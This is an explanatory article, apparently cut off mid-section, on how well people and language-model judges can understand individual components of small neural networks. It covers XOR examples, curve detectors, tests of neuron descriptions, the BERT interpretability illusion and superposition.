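# How well people can understand the parts of a small neural network

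## What the parts of a network are and what it means to understand one

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by a long series of multiplications and additions. The input numbers may stand for the brightness of pixels or the words of a text, and the output numbers for the name of an object or the word likely to come next. The multipliers are set by a training procedure rather than by hand. It adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good, and the result is a large table of numbers without comments or variable names. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from those numbers how a network arrives at its outputs. In much of this work, a researcher picks out one part of the network, inspects it and tries to state what it does. To judge how often such statements are right, one first needs to know what the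 parts are and what would count as understanding one.

### Neurons, weights and layers

The basic computing unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by the weight of that connection, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation, and a ReLU neuron is active when its activation is above zero. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers.

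A network's parameters are its weights and biases. They stay fixed after training, while activations change with each input. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares parameters to the instructions of a compiled program and activations to the contents of its variables. An instruction such as "y = x + 5" means little to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a person can understand a weight only if they understand the activations it connects.

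### A network of nine parameters

Consider the task of detecting that exactly one of two inputs is on, where each input is 0 (off) or 1 (on). Logicians call this function XOR. Jurafsky and Martin recount the proof by Minsky and Papert, from 1969, that a single threshold neuron cannot compute it. Such a neuron divides the plane of possible inputs with a straight line, and no straight line puts (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other. Two hidden neurons are enough to solve the problem:

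h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The network has four weights into the hidden layer, two hidden biases, two weights into the output and an output bias of zero, which makes nine parameters. Jurafsky and Martin, who take the example from Goodfellow and colleagues, also apply a ReLU to the output, which doesn't change the four answers. The last two columns of the table give the output when one hidden neuron is held at zero.

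| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | y with h2 at zero | y with h1 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Both hidden neurons can be described in a few words. The activation of h1 is the number of inputs that are on, and the activation of h2 is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The output is therefore the number of inputs that are on, minus two if both are on. This gives 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are on. The description also explains the weight of −2, which cancels the count of two.

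We can also use the names to predict how a change will affect the network. If we replace the −2 with −1, the correction removes only one from a count of two, so the output should be 1 whenever at least one input is on, and calculating the output gives the same result.

The description "exactly one input is on" is correct for the four input pairs in the table and for few others. For example, if both inputs are 0.5, then h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the output is 1, although neither input is fully on.

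Holding a neuron at zero, as in the last two columns, is an example of ablation, which means removing a part to see what changes. Without h2, the network only counts. Researchers sometimes replace an activation with its average instead of zero, and the choice can matter even in this network. Holding h1 at its average over the four inputs, which is 1, gives an output of 1 on the first three rows and −1 on the last, which looks like a detector for "not both". Holding h1 at zero gives 0 on the first three rows and −2 on the last, which looks more like an inverted detector for "both".

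### Three kinds of knowledge about a part

A component is any part of a network examined as a unit, from one weight to a whole group of layers. A reviewer is a person, or a language model used in place of a person, who inspects a component and says what it does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that the obvious structural pieces, such as neurons and parameters, often don't match meaningful roles, and doubt that a network has one true division into parts.

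A reviewer may know when a component is active, what it computes from its inputs, or how it affects the whole network's output. All three are easy to state for h2. It is active when both inputs are on. It computes the sum of the inputs minus one, with negative results set to zero. It makes the network return 0 instead of 2 when both inputs are on.

A reviewer can have one kind of knowledge without the others. One who only noted which inputs make h1 active would see activity on three of the four rows and might name it "at least one input is on". That name correctly describes when h1 is active but not what it computes, because the activation is 2 on the last row, and a reviewer who trusted the name would predict an output of 1 − 2 = −1 there. A reviewer might also know a component's effect, having learned from ablation that the network fails at some task without it, but have no idea which inputs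 activate it.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, likewise separates explanations of what activates a component from explanations of its downstream effects. The computation between the two should also be treated separately, because a list of activating inputs covers only the inputs that somebody tried, while the weights determine the response to every input.

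### The proposal to zoom in

The current programme of studying networks neuron by neuron and connection by connection began in March 2020 with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). Olah and colleagues observed that most interpretability research looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. They proposed treating individual neurons, and even individual weights, as worth serious investigation, much as early microscopists turned from whole organisms to cells. They mainly studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs.

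They made three claims and called all of them speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of a network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. It corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and often that combination is just a single neuron. In the nine-parameter network, one hidden neuron represents only "both inputs are on", while "exactly one input is on" corresponds to the combination h1 − 2·h2 and not to any single hidden neuron.

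The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together carry out one behaviour. The third claim is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues offered only anecdotal evidence for this, mainly that a few simple features appeared in several image networks.

The word "feature" still has no settled meaning. Williams and colleagues note that researchers use it both for something inside the network and for the property of the world that it represents. Olah tried several definitions and was not satisfied with any of them. Defining a feature as a property that people can put into words excludes features that humans do not understand. If any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", and he thought a definition should distinguish the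 two. One definition he suggested was that a feature is anything that would ideally have its own neuron if the network had enough neurons.

The best-developed example in *Zoom In* is a family of neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these really are curve detectors. Four of them concern when the neurons are active:

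- Images that a computer optimises to activate the neurons contain curves.
- The photographs that activate them most strongly show curves at the expected orientation.
- Artificial drawings activate them if they contain a suitable curve, and straight lines or sharp corners do not do so strongly.
- As a photograph rotates, one neuron falls silent and the neuron for the next orientation takes over.

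Two further arguments concern how the curve detectors compute their outputs. The weights from an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one form a five-by-five grid, and the positive weights lie along a curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the later one instead. The researchers also set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, following their account of how it works, and obtained neurons that behaved much like the originals. This is strong evidence for the account, since a vague or mistaken one would have been hard to turn into working weights.

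The remaining argument is that later neurons use the curve detectors to respond to circles, spirals and other shapes that involve curves. This provides only part of the third kind of knowledge. It describes what the next neurons do with a curve detector, but none of the seven arguments measures how the network's final classifications change without one. Olah and colleagues also conceded that many smaller weights in the circuit had no known role, and that the curve detectors might, in rare cases, respond to something other than curves.

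Small circuits appealed to Olah and colleagues because claims about them can be tested and shown to be wrong. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens after an edit to its weights, as with the −2 above. But a true statement about a dozen neurons explains little about the behaviour of the whole network. A more awkward obstacle was that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. Olah and colleagues traced the problem to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

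### The parts of a language model

Most large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the standard architecture. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach of *Zoom In* to transformers.

At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts out representing the token at that position. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score for each possible next token. Each coordinate of the stream is called a channel. Elhage and colleagues show that one could rotate the whole stream, together with all the weight matrices that connect to it,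 without changing the network's behaviour, so the design doesn't give any single channel a meaning of its own. Each neuron, by contrast, passes through its own nonlinear function, and Olah argues that this often encourages features to line up with neurons.

Some layers of a transformer contain ordinary neurons and others contain attention heads, which move information from one position to another. A head computes three lists of numbers from the stream at each position, called the query, the key and the value, using a separate weight matrix for each. It then scores every position up to and including the current one by multiplying the current position's query by that position's key, entry by entry, and summing the results. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. For example, two positions with scores of 2 and 0 get shares of about 88 and 12 per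 cent. The head mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine where the information comes from, while the values determine what the head moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable, so a reviewer can study them one at a time.

In a transformer with one layer of attention heads and no neurons, researchers could rewrite each head as a pair of tables. Together, the tables show how an earlier token A raises or lowers the probability that C comes next when the current token is B. The researchers said they had much less success in understanding layers of neurons.

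### Whole models, single parts and what "small" means

Each entry in such a table is easy to read, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries per table. A person could explain any one entry and still be unable to understand the head as a whole, let alone the network.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) names the two abilities involved. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, such as whether it is guaranteed to reach a unique solution. The terms are still used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, sorts its models by them.

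The nine-parameter network meets both standards, but meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats every simulatable model as decomposable too. On Lipton's wording this does not follow, because someone could work out every row of the XOR table by hand without noticing that h1 counts the inputs that are on and h2 detects when both are. All three kinds of knowledge about a component belong with decomposability. They explain the whole network only if the reviewer also knows how the parts combine, as in the sentence about counting the inputs and taking away two.

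Lipton attached a warning to each notion. A linear model with very many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to take in than a compact neural network, so the type of model matters less than its size. An intuitive reading of a part may also be fragile. For example, the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

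Here, a "small" network has between about ten and some tens of millions of parameters. By Olah's figure, the large language models of 2022 reached hundreds of billions, roughly ten thousand times the top of that range. Elhage and colleagues set their limit by depth instead, studying transformers of at most two layers, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96. The range of parameter counts is wide enough that, for some networks in it, a person can have one of Lipton's two abilities without the other. Reading ten million parameters at one per second would take about 116 days without a break, not counting any multiplication. Listing every case becomes impractical at even smaller sizes, since 30 on-off inputs allow more than a billion combinations. So for all but the tiniest of these networks, a reviewer can understand the computation only through the parts.

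## How to test whether a reviewer understands a component

A reviewer who says that a neuron detects curves may be right, or may have a description that fits only the examples they have seen. To test this, researchers usually ask the reviewer to predict how the network will respond to a new input, then compare the prediction with what the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines an explanation's usefulness as the probability that a person predicts the network's behaviour correctly with the explanation, minus the probability without it. The subtraction removes credit for lucky guesses and for anything people could have worked out without the explanation.

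Image matching and intruder detection test only whether the reviewer can recognise what activates a component. Explanation scoring tests a written description of the component. In hand simulation, the reviewer is given the weights and has to work out the network's output.

### Matching images to a unit

*Zoom In* relied partly on synthetic images optimised to activate a neuron. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether such images help people predict what a network will do. They also used InceptionV1, and the units they tested were its feature maps. A feature map is the grid of activations produced by applying one neuron's weights at every position in an image.

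A trial had four steps:

1. The participant saw nine reference images that activate the unit strongly on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it weakly on the other.
2. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each end of the unit's range.
3. The participant chose the photograph that they thought would activate the unit strongly, and rated their confidence.
4. The screen showed the correct answer.

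Someone who guesses is right half the time. The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% of the time with photographs. People who knew image networks well did no better than others, and units that looked especially clear were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

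These figures are close to the best people can do, because Borowski and colleagues designed the task to be easy. The two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range, and a participant could often succeed by noticing a shared colour or texture. The researchers said they were often surprised when participants found the right image, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

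Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to compare networks. They had reason to expect larger networks to be easier to understand, because fewer features have to share a unit when there are more units. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image networks, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. The networks had between 6.8 million parameters (InceptionV1) and 89 million, and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images.

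Neither kind of scale improved people's scores. With photographs as references, they scored about 80% on all nine networks, and slightly lower on the newest designs than on InceptionV1. But the largest network was only about thirteen times the size of the smallest. The experiment also tested only single units, so it doesn't show whether the larger networks contained clearer features spread over several units.

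Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the networks. They kept the same reference images but took the two query photographs from slightly less extreme points in the unit's range, starting with the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic images. Units that were easy to match in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder one. Image matching therefore tests whether people know when a component is active, and in its usual form it tests this only for the inputs that activate the component most and least.

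### Replacing the participants

Researchers now use both experiments mainly as a standard for judging automated measures, because asking people is slow and expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues replaced the participant with a program that picks the query photograph most similar to one of the strongly activating references. Its choices matched people's fairly well in the early layers of one network, but not in the later ones.

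A year later, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used a better measure of visual similarity, which its developers had tuned to human judgements. For each query photograph, their program calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If the correct photograph gets the higher result, the program is treated as likely to choose it, and a larger gap makes that choice more likely. The unit's score is the probability of a correct choice, averaged over 20 trials.

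The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy on the same units. The researchers estimated that even an ideal measure would reach only about 0.82, because the human figures rest on about 30 answers per unit and contain some noise. To test the score on units that nobody had examined before, they also picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks and asked 236 new participants to do the task. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

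Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used the automated score to compare 835 networks. InceptionV1 scored highest, and networks that classified images more accurately tended to have less readable units, with a correlation of about −0.54. The networks differed in many other ways, so the correlation alone doesn't show that accuracy makes units harder to read. The main comparison also used the most extreme photographs, as the easy version of the human task did.

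Other automated measures don't use the two-choice task. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) rates how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and whether they mix several themes. It also reports user studies that compare these ratings with human perception.

### Scoring a written description

Recognising a matching image does not require a reviewer to say what a unit does. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed a test for descriptions in words, with language models in place of the human reviewers. It has three steps:

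1. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model, receives texts that activate a neuron, together with the activation at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. A language model that has the description but not the activations predicts how active the neuron will be at each token of a set of texts.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

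If a stands for the actual activations, p for the predicted ones, and ā and p̄ for their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and it is about 0 for predictions unrelated to the neuron. Wrong descriptions can still score high, even when they are incompatible with each other. For example, the hidden neuron h1 of the nine-parameter network has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. The correct description, "the number of inputs that are on", predicts exactly those values and scores 1. The mistaken description "at least one input is on" predicts 0, 1, 1 and 1, so its score is 1/√(2 × 0.75), or about 0.82. Another mistaken description, "both inputs are on", predicts 0, 0, 0 and 1 and also scores about 0.82.

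Few real neurons scored as high. OpenAI's announcement of the work reported scores for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* cites an average score of 0.147 for one layer. A low score can mean that the description is bad, that the neuron is polysemantic, or that it responds to something people have no word for. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote, so bad descriptions explain at least some of the low scores.

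Predicting a number for every token is expensive, so EleutherAI, a research group, built a cheaper method for describing and scoring the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an added network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The group estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about 1,300 dollars with an openly available model, compared with about 200,000 dollars for earlier methods. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), this system and the one by Bills and colleagues dominate current practice.

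The method that takes less work replaces the numbers with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the judge reads the description and a short text, and says whether anything in the text fits the description. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the judge says whether those tokens fit the description. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating texts to which the judge says yes and the share of other texts to which it says no. A judge who always says yes gets 50%, as does one who flips a coin. Yes-or-no questions discard information about how strongly the component activates. For h1, the description "at least one input is on" would score 100% in detection because it separates the three active cases from the inactive one.

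Simulation, detection and fuzzing all measure how well a reviewer knows when a component is active. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might help later layers predict a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and a perfect score for "activates on full stops" would not show which. The description also doesn't cover how the network computes the activation, so it may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

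*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked the GPT-4 descriptions in two stricter ways. The first treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. The second tested whether changing the neuron's activation changes the network's behaviour in the way the description implies. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores from GPT-4 made many errors in the first check and had little or no success in the second. A reviewer who wants to edit a network, not just label its parts, would need descriptions that pass the second check.

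### How well language-model judges agree with people

An explanation's score depends on the judge as well as the description. Bills and colleagues hired people to write and score descriptions for comparison. According to Bau Lab's summary, larger language models were better at predicting activations from a description, but none matched people. EleutherAI reported that language models' descriptions resemble those people find. This similarity is weaker evidence of reliability than the unit-by-unit comparison for images, because two similar descriptions may contain the same mistake.

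The choice of judge also affects the result. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) reanalysed fuzzing results for 500 randomly chosen features of a small version of GPT-2. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 86.4% on descriptions of these features, while Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had 81.2%. A difference of five points between two sets of features may therefore mean little if different judges scored them.

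Chen's main finding was that a judge could have done better without reading the descriptions. The software that prepared the test cut each activating text to 17 tokens around the point where the feature was most active, so the strongest activation fell on the ninth token in 91% of them. Answering yes whenever the ninth token is marked, regardless of the words, gives a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, while the language models averaged 83.8%. The stored results do not record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. When the marks in the non-activating texts were placed at random, this rule still reached 88%.

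The simulation test of Bills and colleagues has a similar weakness. Its data files list the texts with the strongest activations first. A rule that predicts activity throughout the first five texts gets an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, so the comparison somewhat favors it.

The judges may not have used such shortcuts. In the few fuzzing cases where the position of the mark pointed to the wrong answer, 16 for each judge, the language models rarely followed it. But a high score is not good evidence for a description if a rule that never reads the description would score just as high. Chen proposes reporting the rule's score beside the judge's, and also testing the judge with descriptions of other features. On texts cut at random positions, one commercial model's correlation was 0.331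 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions contained some information about when the features were active, though not much.

Chen cites Heap and colleagues (2026), who found that automated scores can be high even for sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights. Such a transformer has learned nothing, so a judge who finds its features easy to describe must be responding to regularities in the text.

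### Why the strongest examples can mislead

People usually start describing a component from the inputs that activate it most strongly, but those inputs can suggest a pattern that the component does not encode. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, a language model from 2018. They ranked sentences by how strongly each activated the model's unit 221 and read the highest-ranked ones.

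The unit's top sentences from Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia reported events and began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a briefcase or pocket. Any one of these lists would have convinced a reviewer that the unit had a simple meaning, but each would have suggested a different one.

To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for one of 25 randomly chosen units, and others contained those for one of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all the units. Another 29 sets contained randomly chosen sentences. The annotators knew which collection of texts the sentences came from, but not how the researchers had selected them.

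| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

Across four collections of text, the average unit had 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions looked just as meaningful as the units did.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this to how BERT represents similar sentences by similar lists of numbers, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, and the furthest sentences in one region have little in common with the furthest in another. A pattern in the top ten may therefore appear only because the ten sentences are neighbours. The researchers also listed annotator error as a possible cause, and the last row of the table shows that people sometimes see patterns in random sentences.

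Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the list of numbers that BERT produces for a whole sentence. These coordinates resemble the channels of a residual stream, which have no built-in meaning, so it is not very surprising that random directions did just as well. The problem may be less severe for ordinary neurons, but reviewers can guard against it for any component with little effort by looking at its top examples in several different collections of data.

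Disagreement between annotators also limits how closely an automated judge can match them. If two people often disagree about whether ten sentences have a pattern, no judge can consistently agree with both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, to measure how consistently people interpret the same explanation.

### Finding the intruder

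Intruder detection tests whether a reviewer understands a component without relying on a written description. The reviewer sees five examples, four of which activate the component, and has to pick out the one that does not. For a neuron that responds to curves, four of the images might show a wheel, a cup, an arch and a coiled rope, while the fifth shows a brick wall. Paulo and Belrose (2026) evaluate the features of sparse autoencoders without explanations, and researchers have also applied intruder detection to small pieces of weight matrices.

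A reviewer who guesses is right one time in five. To compare this with a test that has a different number of options, one can rescale the result so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 1:

corrected score = (share correct − chance) / (1 − chance)

If a reviewer finds the intruder 60% of the time, the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.5. A reviewer who knows the answer half the time and guesses otherwise would also find it 60% of the time, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. On the two-choice image task, the same formula turns 92% into 0.84 and 80% into 0.60. By this measure, at least, a reviewer who scores 60% on intruders did almost as well as the crowd workers who scored 80% on images.

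The formula assumes that a reviewer either knows the answer or guesses among all five examples. Suppose a reviewer can always rule out two examples but has no idea about the other three. They will be right a third of the time, for a corrected score of about 0.17, without ever knowing the answer. Small samples can also inflate the score. In ten trials, someone who guesses has a 12% chance of finding at least four intruders, for a corrected score of 0.25 or more. A survey of thousands of components with ten trials each would contain many such lucky results.

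The test measures whether a reviewer can recognise something that a component's activating examples have in common. This is part of knowing when the component is active, but how much of that knowledge the test checks depends on the intruder. A brick wall is easy to separate from four curved objects, but a sharp zigzag would be harder and would test whether the reviewer had noticed the curves or only the outlines. Even a reviewer with a high score may be unable to name the common property, and it may not be the property the component responds to.

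Intruder detection is also vulnerable to the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues described. If the four activating sentences are the strongest from a single collection of text, they will often resemble one another even for a random direction in BERT, so an unrelated sentence will stand out. Taking examples from several collections, and from moderate as well as extreme activations, makes this less likely.

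### Calculating a network by hand

Hand simulation is the only one of the four tests that gives the reviewer the weights. It measures simulatability in Lipton's sense, which applies to a whole model more naturally than to one component. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tried hand simulation on 1,000 people in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had made a full attempt.

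Each participant worked with a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions), a logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum into a probability), and a neural network with a handful of ReLU neurons. All of the models took two to five numbers as input and returned yes or no.

For the first question, the participant received an input and calculated the output. The logistic regression and the network came as worksheets with a blank for every product and sum, so the task required only arithmetic. For the second question, the participant had to say what the output would be if one of the input numbers changed slightly. They could still see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Slack and colleagues chose the inputs so that guessing would be right half the time on each question. Always answering that the output stays the same would also be right half the time on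 the second question.

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Someone who guessed on both questions would get both right a quarter of the time. On the original input, the corrected score was about 0.2 for the neural network and 0.54 for the decision tree. On the changed input, the result for the network was not reliably better than guessing.

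Anyone who can multiply and add can answer the first question without knowing what the neurons do. The second comes closer to testing understanding, since participants spent much less time on it and evidently did not repeat the whole calculation. It resembles predicting how an edit will affect the nine-parameter network, except that the input changes instead of a weight. Poor results on either question may be partly due to the worksheets, and Slack and colleagues suspected that some participants had not understood the task.

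The researchers also tested whether they could predict how hard a model is to follow by counting every arithmetic and logical operation the computer performs for a given input. In one example, a short path through a decision tree took 17 operations and a longer path through the same tree took 32. People needed more time as the count rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network.

The evidence on accuracy is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose for decision trees, but showed no clear trend within the logistic regressions or the neural networks. Those two types also did not overlap in their number of operations, so the experiment does not show whether the networks were harder because they had more operations or because they were networks. Slack and colleagues suggested that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations.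 But only neural networks reached that number in the study, so it did not test whether a decision tree or a regression with as many operations would be easier.

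## Properties that make a component easy or hard to read

People understand some components far better than others, as the image-matching experiments showed. A component should be easier to read if it responds to one concept, has few inputs and outputs, is either on or off, plays the same role whatever the network is given, and has an effect that does not depend on many other parts. Researchers have measured some of these influences on readability, but much of the evidence for them is argument rather than measurement.

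### Five helpful properties

A component that responds to one concept needs only one description, and a reviewer can use that description for every weight attached to it. Such a component is almost by definition easier to describe, at least in terms of the inputs that activate it. Researchers have measured when neurons have this property and when they lose it, using artificial data whose features they know in advance.

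A component is easier to read when it has **few inputs and outputs**. A reviewer has to account for the incoming weights to explain what the component computes, and for the outgoing weights to explain what it affects. Hidden neuron h2 in the nine-parameter network has two incoming weights and one outgoing weight. A neuron with 1,000 inputs is harder to read, even if most of its weights are tiny, because 1,000 contributions of 0.01 add up to 10. The evidence from people is indirect because the hand-simulation experiment by Slack and colleagues tested whole models, not single components.

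**On or off.** If a component has only two states, a description of when it is active covers everything it can pass on. On the four XOR inputs, the neuron h2 has only two states but h1 has more, which is why "at least one input is on" failed as a name for h1. Magnitude also carries meaning in a small transformer's circuit for counting brackets. This case for on-off components is based on how much a description has to contain, not on a finding about reviewers.

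**A component is easier to read if it plays the same role on all inputs.** A reviewer sees only a small sample of inputs and has to assume that the component does the same thing on the rest. Olah points out that the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can check it case by case. The weights are a finite description that covers the whole space, but they help only if the activations they connect keep the same meaning from one input to the next. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that this can fail in BERT, where the units they examined seemed to mean different things in different collections of text.

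**Independence from other parts.** Suppose the output of the XOR network also passes through a ReLU. The effect of removing h2 then depends on h1. If h1 is active, removing h2 can change the output from 0 to 2, but if h1 is held at zero, the output is 0 with or without h2. If a component's effect depended on ten other on-off parts, a reviewer might have to consider 1,024 combinations.

The support for independence comes from comparisons with software. Olah compares the task to reverse engineering a program, which requires dividing the computer's memory into variables that make sense separately. In a LessWrong post, Nina argues that a compressed, modular description of a network would be easier to interpret, much as programmers prefer code divided into short functions with sensible names. Olah agrees that modularity helps but considers it secondary. He thinks a program written as one giant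 function might be difficult to understand, but one whose memory had no coherent variables would be much worse. Neither tested this on reviewers.

### Storing more features than dimensions

The best-studied reason a neuron responds to more than one concept is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to inspect completely.

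Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so the researchers made up their own data. Each input x is a list of n numbers, and each number counts as one feature. A feature is 0 with a probability called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

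Each feature has a direction in the m-dimensional space, given by one column of the weight matrix W. The hidden list h is the sum of the directions of all active features, each multiplied by the feature's value. Multiplying h by Wᵀ (W with rows and columns swapped) measures how far h extends along each direction. The network then adds a bias b for each feature and applies a ReLU.

The matrix WᵀW contains the overlap between every pair of features. If all feature directions have length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them. The network could recover every possible input perfectly only if any two different features had an overlap of 0. This is impossible when there are more features (n) than dimensions (m), because an m-dimensional space can fit only m directions at right angles to one another. The remaining overlaps cause interference, where one active feature looks like a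 slight activation of others.

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x', with more weight on features that the researchers designated as important. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were active:

- If all features were usually active, the two most important ones got a dimension each and the network ignored the other three.
- At a sparsity of 80%, the network represented four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions.
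- At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The same network without the final ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why sparsity matters with an example of two features stored in one dimension. Suppose that each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. The network stores h = x1 − x2, then reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct if at most one feature is active. If both are active, they cancel, and the network reads both as absent. The expected squared error, summed over the two features, is 2p², because both readings are off by 1 with probability p².

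The alternative is to store the first feature perfectly and always output 0 for the second, which gives an expected error of p. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. For features that are active 5% of the time, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without. As p falls, the benefit of representing another feature shrinks in proportion to p, but the expected error from collisions shrinks in proportion to p².

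The ReLU is essential to this because it turns the inactive feature's negative reading into the correct value, zero. Shi and colleagues show that a readout without a nonlinearity would leave at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, no matter how rare the features were.

### The pentagon

The five features, labelled A to E in order around the pentagon, have directions of length 1. Neighbours are 72° apart and have an overlap of cos 72° = 0.31. Features that are not neighbours are 144° apart and have an overlap of cos 144° = −0.81.

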